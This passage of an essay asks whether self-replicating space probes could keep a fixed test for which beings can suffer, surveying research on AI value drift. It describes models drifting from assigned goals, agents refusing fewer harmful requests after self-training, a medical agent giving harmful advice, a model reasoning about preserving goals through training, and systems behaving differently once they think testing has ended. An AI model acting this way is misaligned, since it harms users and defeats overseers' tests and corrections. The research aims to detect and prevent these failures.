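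"AGI and Lock-in" also suggests majority votes to cancel out random drift. Suppose that the mat can suffer and that each copy independently has a 20% chance of missing this. A majority of nine copies would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the probe's detectors missed the signals passing through the mat. Every briefing would then omit those signals, and all nine copies would be wrong. The majority would be wrong about 12% of the time, and adding copies could not bring this below 10%.

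A majority vote also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although mining a creature's home is much worse than passing over some ore. If each copy had only a 40% chance of recognising the mat's suffering, a majority of nine would spare it 27% of the time. A rule that spared it whenever at least two of the nine thought it could suffer would do so 93% of the time. If each copy had a 5% chance of seeing suffering in a mat that had none, this rule would needlessly spare only about 7% of such mats.

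### Drift or learning

Any judgment about the mat's moral status will be new, because the builders never considered such a creature. Finnveden and colleagues list three signs that a judge's values have drifted, and each could appear in this case.

| Sign of drift | How it might appear in the case of the mat |
|---|---|
| The new judgement plainly contradicts the original values | A judge agrees that the mat suffers, but rules that it doesn't count because it can't reason |
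| A less-informed copy, after hearing a short and faithful summary, is confident that the better-informed one has broken a rule it never wanted broken | A judge rules that pain counts for nothing if it takes three days to spread, and a copy that hears this reason rejects it |
| The verdict depends on things that the judges themselves think irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments | Copies that hear about the units first say no, and copies that hear about the whole mat first say yes |

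The less-informed copy can act as a check because it hasn't heard the arguments that might have corrupted the better-informed one. It could also question the better-informed copy about its reasoning, and a separate AI could search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed copy object.

Suppose instead that a judge studies the mat for a year and finds that damage signals from every part of it feed into one store of information, which later affects what the mat does. The judge concludes that the mat can suffer. This may surprise a less-informed copy, but it breaks no rule, because the criterion covers whatever can suffer. The judge has learned something about the mat without changing its criterion. If it had decided that only fast pain matters, its criterion would have drifted, even if its beliefs about the mat had stayed the same.

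A change in the concept of suffering itself is harder to classify. A judge might conclude that any system that works to avoid damage can suffer, even if it feels nothing. That could be a discovery about suffering, or the judge could now be using the word for something else. If copies of the judge reached the same conclusion whatever the order of the arguments, and less-informed copies accepted a summary of it, the scheme would treat the change as learning. In effect, the scheme would count as learning any change that the original judge would accept after a fair explanation.

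That is a workable test of loyalty to the builders, but it can't show whether they were right. A judge that learned about suffering only from animals with nerves might reject the mat in every order and from every summary, and the test would find no drift because the judge's criteria hadn't changed. The methods would also block improvements that the original judge couldn't recognise. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could suppress changes that come from reflection, and they hope many institutions would welcome such changes.

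"AGI and Lock-in" also considers the possibility that careful reflection leads everyone to much the same behaviour, perhaps because there are moral truths to find. In that case, a judge that reflected for long enough would overcome its builders' blind spots, and only institutions that refused to reflect could keep their own values.

### Declining to decide

If a piece of information keeps setting off these alarms, an institution that fears drift could stop thinking about it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could settle for an option that is less than ideal but certainly not catastrophic, and design simple AI systems to recognise the information and keep it from the judges. In the extreme, it could avoid philosophy altogether. Its values might then stay stable even if reflection would have shown them to be incoherent.

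A probe can be cautious by leaving the mat's moon alone and mining a barren asteroid. If the builders made that the default, a probe that refused to decide would lose some time and ore, but it would destroy the mat if the default were construction. The filter also needs a cautious default. Evidence about creatures without nerves would divide the judges, so a filter might learn to block it, and then no judge would hear about the next mat. The builders could guard against this by requiring the probe to spare any creature that the blocked evidence concerned.

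Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and stagnates, because it would seldom face a question its founders hadn't considered. A lineage of probes can't stagnate in that way, since it will keep facing new questions on new worlds.

### Getting the probe to ask and obey

A stored judge is useless if the probe never starts it, and a probe that classifies the mat as mineral slime will see no reason to. The builders could require a hearing in every system before any mining, but a hearing that delayed the mining would put the probe at the same disadvantage against careless rivals as a survey of the same length.

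Finnveden and colleagues divide obedience into two questions: whether a system, here the probe, knows what the judge would say, and whether it is motivated to act accordingly. The first is fairly easy to test, because the judge can supply the right answer. For the second, they suggest simulating the situations that matter most, often resetting the system to a state that has passed the tests, and having copies with less exposure approve its decisions.

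"AGI and Lock-in" also points out a weakness in the tests. A system might behave badly only when it meets something that its testers couldn't have faked. An alien biosphere would be very hard to fake, so a system that met a real one might conclude that the test was over. The paper proposes supervising the system whenever something unprecedented appears and inspecting its internal computations. A supervisor could watch for a change of goals without hearing the argument that caused it, and so avoid being persuaded too. A probe's supervisor and its instruments would come from the same factory as everything else, so faults like Kowald's worn parts and Phoenix's faulty arm could affect them as well.

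### Judges thousands of light years apart

Where communication allows, Finnveden and colleagues lean towards having one central institution interpret a complex goal. It could put a lot of effort into getting each interpretation right, and a system that met an unfamiliar case would ask it for guidance. When the values gave no clear answer, everyone could follow a single ruling. Systems that kept their own versions of the values would be more likely to diverge and might come into conflict.

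The probe that found the mat could ask home, but the answer would take 20,000 years. The delay would do little harm, because a probe can reverse a decision to spare a moon but not a decision to mine it. It could leave the mat alone and build from asteroids while it waited. By the time the answer arrived, the probe's descendants would be 20 generations and 100 light years further on, and the moon would still be there. MacAskill imagines small settler craft that build radio telescopes to receive later instructions, but somebody at home would have to be listening for the question two million years after launch.

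Regional interpreters would be quicker. One that served every star within 100 light years would cover about 17,000 stars and could answer within 200 years. The galaxy would need about six million of them. All would start from the same stored mind, but each would hear different cases and build up its own precedents.

On LessWrong, readers of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, doubted that distant colonies could stay alike, and one could not see how star systems would communicate often enough to avoid diverging. Finnveden and colleagues had argued that each expedition could stay true to the original on its own if its values were stable and it had enough error correction. This argument holds for the stored judge, which needs no contact to remain identical, but it is less convincing for the judge's verdicts, because each colony writes its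 own briefings.

Suppose a second branch finds similar mats on the other side of the galaxy and decides that they can't suffer. By the time the branches meet, the first has spared such creatures for a million years while the second has mined their moons. Finnveden and colleagues say that a procedure fixed in advance and perfectly preserved could settle such differences, but they don't specify one. The branches could first compare their stored judges bit by bit. If the judges matched, the disagreement must have come from the evidence or the briefings, so the branches could pool their recordings and put the case to fresh copies. Both could follow the more protective verdict until they had an answer. If the judges differed, at least one had changed, and copies from other branches might show which.

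Nothing would force the losing branch to accept the result. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles one could hold it indefinitely. A branch whose conduct had drifted could then keep its star systems and continue to follow its own verdict.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that one power could keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. He says that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. A moral-status criterion doesn't need a single ruler, and the probes would cross the galaxy in 20 million years, long before those competitors arrived. But without a ruler, the criterion would depend on each branch's willingness to obey its judge.

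### Whether the criterion should last

There is a good case for keeping the criterion fixed, because drift doesn't tend to improve it. Competition favours probes that skip the survey, failing sensors make creatures harder to notice, and a mat under the ice can't argue for itself. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking over permanently. They suggest that people might want to secure basic human rights, for example, for a very long time.

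The case against a stored judge is that its builders may be wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have had worse moral defects than today's, and that many people at the time would have seen no problem. Builders in any period could make the same mistake. A reader of *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about how lock-in might happen, described an AI loyal to the wrong values that makes life good for humans or their descendants while other sentient beings suffer permanently, and compared this to factory farming on a larger scale. A criterion based on suffering is meant to prevent that outcome, but a judge that recognises suffering only in beings with nerve cells could still bring it about.

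The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older generations die and others with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morality, in which case progress may need new minds not too firmly trained in the prevailing views. A lineage that consulted the same mind for 20 million years would give up that source of progress. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could enforce agreements indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them. Similarly, probes could keep applying a criterion after all the builders' descendants at home had rejected it.

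Finnveden and colleagues favour a middle course, in which an institution resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They also note that a group could fix its values gradually as it became more confident in them. Probe builders could do this for a while by launching with a provisional criterion and continuing to think about it, as long as the probes could recognise a genuine correction. A correction sent 10,000 years after launch would take about 50 years to reach the leading probes, which would then be 50 light years away.

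Builders could also let judges add to the kinds of being that count morally, but never remove any. Wrongly removing a kind could leave a creature without its home, which is worse than the probes losing some ore because a judge wrongly added one. But a lineage might add so many kinds that it had nowhere left to mine, and careless probes would then take its place.

Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts that digital minds could preserve values perfectly but regards this as a danger. It proposes ways to break a lock-in, including random noise in a neural network's weights, machines that eventually stop working, and regular restarts. Finnveden and colleagues use restarts to preserve values, whereas Formation Research hopes that restarting an AI ruler would interrupt its control and give others a chance to step in. At a frontier star there may be nobody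 to step in, in which case a restart would only bring back the original judge. Noise would change the judge, but random changes would probably make its verdicts worse more often than better.

### What the judges are owed

The judges may themselves have moral status. Finnveden and colleagues warn that some of their methods, including frequent resets, would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that an institution relying on such methods might be a moral catastrophe if AI systems have moral status too. They add only that it may be possible to design minds that this treatment wouldn't harm.

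With nine judges at each of 100 billion stars, a lineage would start 900 billion minds, and each would help decide one case before the probe deleted that mind. If these judges could suffer, the criterion would protect both them and the mat, and a probe that distressed them would violate it. Testing the judges might be worse than using them. To illustrate how testers could learn a person's motives, Finnveden and colleagues describe thousands of conversations with digital copies of that person, some under great stress or on drugs.

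The builders could try to design a judge that felt nothing, but it might be worse at its job. An emulated human knows pain from experience, while a judge without feelings would know it only from descriptions and would have less information to use when a creature matched none of them. If it were worse, the builders would have to choose between a judge they might mistreat and one more likely to misjudge the mat.

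Deletion could also harm a judge that never suffered in its work. *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for a future shared by humans and AIs, describes "pattern death", the loss of continued and connected wellbeing, as a danger to both. It recommends keeping archives, including saved neural weights, from which later communities might restore the dead. A probe could store each judge after its ruling instead of deleting it. A judge that can suffer counts under the criterion, but it is still an open question whether painless deletion would wrong it. The builders would have to answer that question before launch or leave it to the judges.

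## Present AI models and whether values pass to copies and successors

A stored judge would probably be an AI model, and present AI models are the closest thing to a probe's mind that anyone can experiment on. Their values come from training, and they increasingly help train their own successors. None of the research in this section concerns probes or moral status, so applying it to moral-status criteria is an inference.

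Copying a model is very different from training a successor. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them to predict text. Copying it means copying a file, and the error-correcting codes that would protect a stored judge would also protect the model, so even the last probe could run exactly the model that the builders launched.

Developers train a model by giving it examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting its weights slightly to shrink the gap. A successor may start from its parent's weights (fine-tuning) or from random ones, and it often learns from text that an earlier model produced (distillation).

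A checksum cannot show whether training has changed a model's values. It could confirm that the written criterion was intact, but how the model identifies suffering, and how much the criterion affects its actions, depend on the same weights that store its grammar and chemistry. A week's training on a new kind of ice would change many of those weights, so a checksum of the weights would fail whether or not the model's judgement of suffering had changed. The builders would have to test the model's behaviour instead, which means guessing in advance which questions matter.

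### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Training can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and throw away any answer that contains anything else.
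3. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A language model that has been made to prefer cats can pass that preference to a second model through training data that contains only numbers. After training on number sequences generated by the first model (the teacher), the second (the student) sometimes answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they had independent starting weights. They also gave a mathematical argument that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

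Nief and colleagues doubt that traits spread dependably this way. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. One student, built on Qwen, was trained under a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in 97.9% of its answers about animals under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under the usual Qwen prompt.

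That fragility gives a probe's builders little reassurance. A parent probe tests its child in the factory, so if a changed value affects behavior only in some settings, the child could pass every test and still misjudge creatures on a moon where conditions are very different.

Later experiments found the effect in more settings. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all 160 million weights of Pythia-160M, a small model. They then varied what the teacher and student had in common. For each pairing, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did, and measured how much more those students favoured it than their matched controls did.

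| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every count was well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared base model, though sharing one helps a great deal. This counts against the explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which holds that teacher and student must start from the same weights because otherwise the same quirks in the numbers wouldn't correspond to the same bias. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general ability,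 so the figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal that carried the preference by replacing the numbers in the lists with random draws, matching only how often each number had come first in the teacher's answers. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Much of the preference lay in a slight excess of some numbers over others, so inspecting the lists for animals would have revealed nothing.

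In another set of experiments, the student wrote the training text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A parent probe that only corrected its child's work could therefore pass on its own quirks.

The same channel might carry a good criterion as well as a bad quirk, and might help a lineage that trained each generation on its parent's outputs keep its concern for suffering. But most students in these experiments acquired only part of the teacher's preference, so a value passed on only in this way would probably fade over the generations. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one the teacher had. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies with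 owl-loving teachers don't show whether the student has come to love owls or is only preoccupied with them. A student of a probe that protected suffering creatures might likewise become preoccupied with suffering without any inclination to prevent it.

It may be possible to detect such changes. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the trait corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working, and cancelling that direction removes nearly all the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without the training data. A probe that still had its ancestor's weights could compare each successor's weights with them in this way. However, the method looks for directions that correspond to words, and a slightly narrower idea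 of suffering might not correspond to any word.

### Drift while the weights stay the same

A model's conduct can also change while it works, without any training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave a model a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the fund's holdings. The model then received emails and news articles that pressured it toward a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered it to change goals. They scored drift from 0 (no more drift than without the pressure) to 1.

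When the prompt stated only that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When it added that profit was the "one and only goal", drift under this pressure nearly disappeared. This is encouraging for a criterion stored as a sentence, since its wording is easy to improve.

In a harder version, the model had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell the old ones. Across all the models, drift showed up more in failures to undo earlier actions than in new actions.

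Shulman's Eudaimonians, who postpone happiness until the race is over, follow this kind of plan, as does a probe that builds first and surveys for life afterwards. The models seem to have drifted mainly because they imitated their own past actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, models drifted much less. When they kept the phase but replaced the model's past actions with gibberish, models tended to continue the gibberish. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

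Newer models do better on the original test but can inherit drift from other models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had each model take over a run partway through, after GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several kept drifting, and others seemed to recognise the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered reliably, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the version with a 32-step temporary goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to put patients in order, most models recovered.

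A lineage could copy its model and its criterion perfectly and still pass on bad conduct if each child read its parent's log. A child that inherited a record of 300 moons mined without a survey would have 300 examples to imitate. Starting each child from a stored state, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest for their judges, would remove these examples, but also everything useful in the log.

Menon and colleagues also replaced the system prompt in the middle of a run, so that the old goal became the wrong one. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. A probe might likewise keep its old definition of suffering after its builders broadcast a better one, even if it had no motive to resist the change.

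Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in a prompt, not goals a model had acquired in training. A probe would need trained goals to follow its prompt.

### Agents that improve themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied AI agents that learn from their own work. In one experiment, two seven-billion-parameter models trained themselves for 200 steps by inventing and solving coding problems. The researchers tested the models with harmful requests every ten steps, and the share of safe responses declined as training went on. A different agent, which operated a computer, avoided phishing sites before it trained itself but clicked on them afterwards.

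The training rewarded solving coding problems and gave no reward for either unsafe behaviour or caution. Similarly, a probe that trained itself to mine faster would not be scored on how it treated living things unless its builders made that part of the score.

Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any training. They had an agent built on a large Qwen model complete a standard set of software repairs three times and store notes on the strategies it used. Before the repairs, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With access to its notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change, so a bit-by-bit comparison of the model would not have revealed the problem.

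Other agents with stored experience learned shortcuts. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of which actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models chose the action with the best record over the one that served the current user. One medical agent, whose history favoured reassurance, told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. A probe with records of surveys that nearly always found nothing could similarly learn to skip them.

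These runs are far too short to show what would happen over 20,000 generations. Three rounds of note-taking are too few to show whether the decline would level off, as errors do in Orgel's equation when α is below 1, or continue to zero, as in Kowald's. The builders of these agents also didn't try to make caution last. The experiments do show that checks on the model file alone would miss a large change in behavior.

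### From one release to the next

AI companies replace their models every few months, so comparing generations gives a rough picture of what happens to values across real successors. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested two generations of four model families with harmful requests. The requests' success rates rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude models were still the least harmful overall. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values models express became more tightly clustered from one generation to the next, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5, and that the alignment training method affected where they clustered.

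Companies were not trying to keep their models' values constant, so some of this change was deliberate and doesn't count as drift. But safety got worse in two model families whose makers presumably wanted it to improve.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that, by default, the behaviour that companies choose for today's models will strongly influence much more powerful ones later. If so, values may persist across generations of models even if training doesn't pass them on exactly. Similar persistence in probes would help builders who gave the first probe the right moral-status criterion, but it would also make an early mistake hard to remove.

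Screening successors to keep their values aligned can backfire. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* simulates models that inherit beliefs from their parents, with a test that favours those that appear well aligned. Without mutation, chance and the starting beliefs mostly decide the outcome. With even a little mutation, harmful beliefs can spread if they score well on the test or are inherited alongside others that do. The result depends on how closely a belief's test score tracks its real value. For a probe that judges aliens, the match might be poor, because the test cases would come from Earth.

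### Models that reason about their own training

The theory of goal preservation predicts that a capable agent will resist changes to its goals, and a present model shows early signs of the relevant reasoning. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considers how its actions in what it takes to be training will shape later models. They work at Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests mentioned neither training nor future models.

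GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a model could behave well during training to avoid correction and act on its real goals later. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which models learn to think about how their work will be graded.

The report documents reasoning but does not show that it preserved any goal. If such reasoning did become effective, a probe could use it to defend its criterion against careless retraining, but it could defend a misreading of the criterion just as well. A parent that examined only the finished child would have trouble telling which one the child was defending. This is one reason Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training.

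### Von Neumann's scheme in software

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton to AI that improves itself. Software does not need to build a physical copy, so their program simulates itself instead.

| Von Neumann's automaton | Self-improving program |
|---|---|
| Constructor A builds a machine from its description | A simulator runs a program from its source code |
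| Copier B duplicates the description | A copier duplicates the source code and feeds it to the simulator |
| Controller C directs the others | A supervisor directs the others |
| Device D does everything else | An evaluator scores the simulated run, and a modifier rewrites the code to raise the score |

Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard theorem about computation, guarantees that a program can be written to work on its own code. The program simulates that code for a limited number of steps, judges the result and produces a revised version, which can then do the same.

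The criterion was part of D in von Neumann's machine. In the program, D also determines which changes count as improvements. If the evaluator scores only speed, a revision can drop the criterion and still count as an improvement. Putting the criterion into the evaluator helps, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the program can rewrite any part of itself, including the evaluator and the code that does the rewriting.

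Self-checking has two other limits under the theory. The simulation has to stop after a fixed number of steps, so it can't reveal a fault that appears later. And no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement, though a probe could still recognise many particular changes as good or bad.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improving systems degrade below a certain threshold, like von Neumann's minimum complexity, and can keep improving above it. They think a system reaches this threshold when it can simulate its own workings accurately enough to find and fix faults. They judge that current models have only "quasi-introspection", with incomplete access to their own weights and processes. A current model's account of its own values would therefore be a poor substitute for inspecting the model from outside.

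They also describe model collapse, in which successive models trained on their predecessors' outputs lose variety, and note that even a perfect self-model would not prevent it. A criterion based on suffering may be especially vulnerable to this, because the unusual cases that teach a model to recognise pain in an octopus or a colony organism make up a small part of its training data.

Present self-improving AI systems mostly avoid decline by relying on outside tests, such as sets of software problems with known answers. A probe could also test its factory's work this way, since a bad weld breaks. But it could check its judgement of suffering only against the examples its builders packed and any that later generations added.
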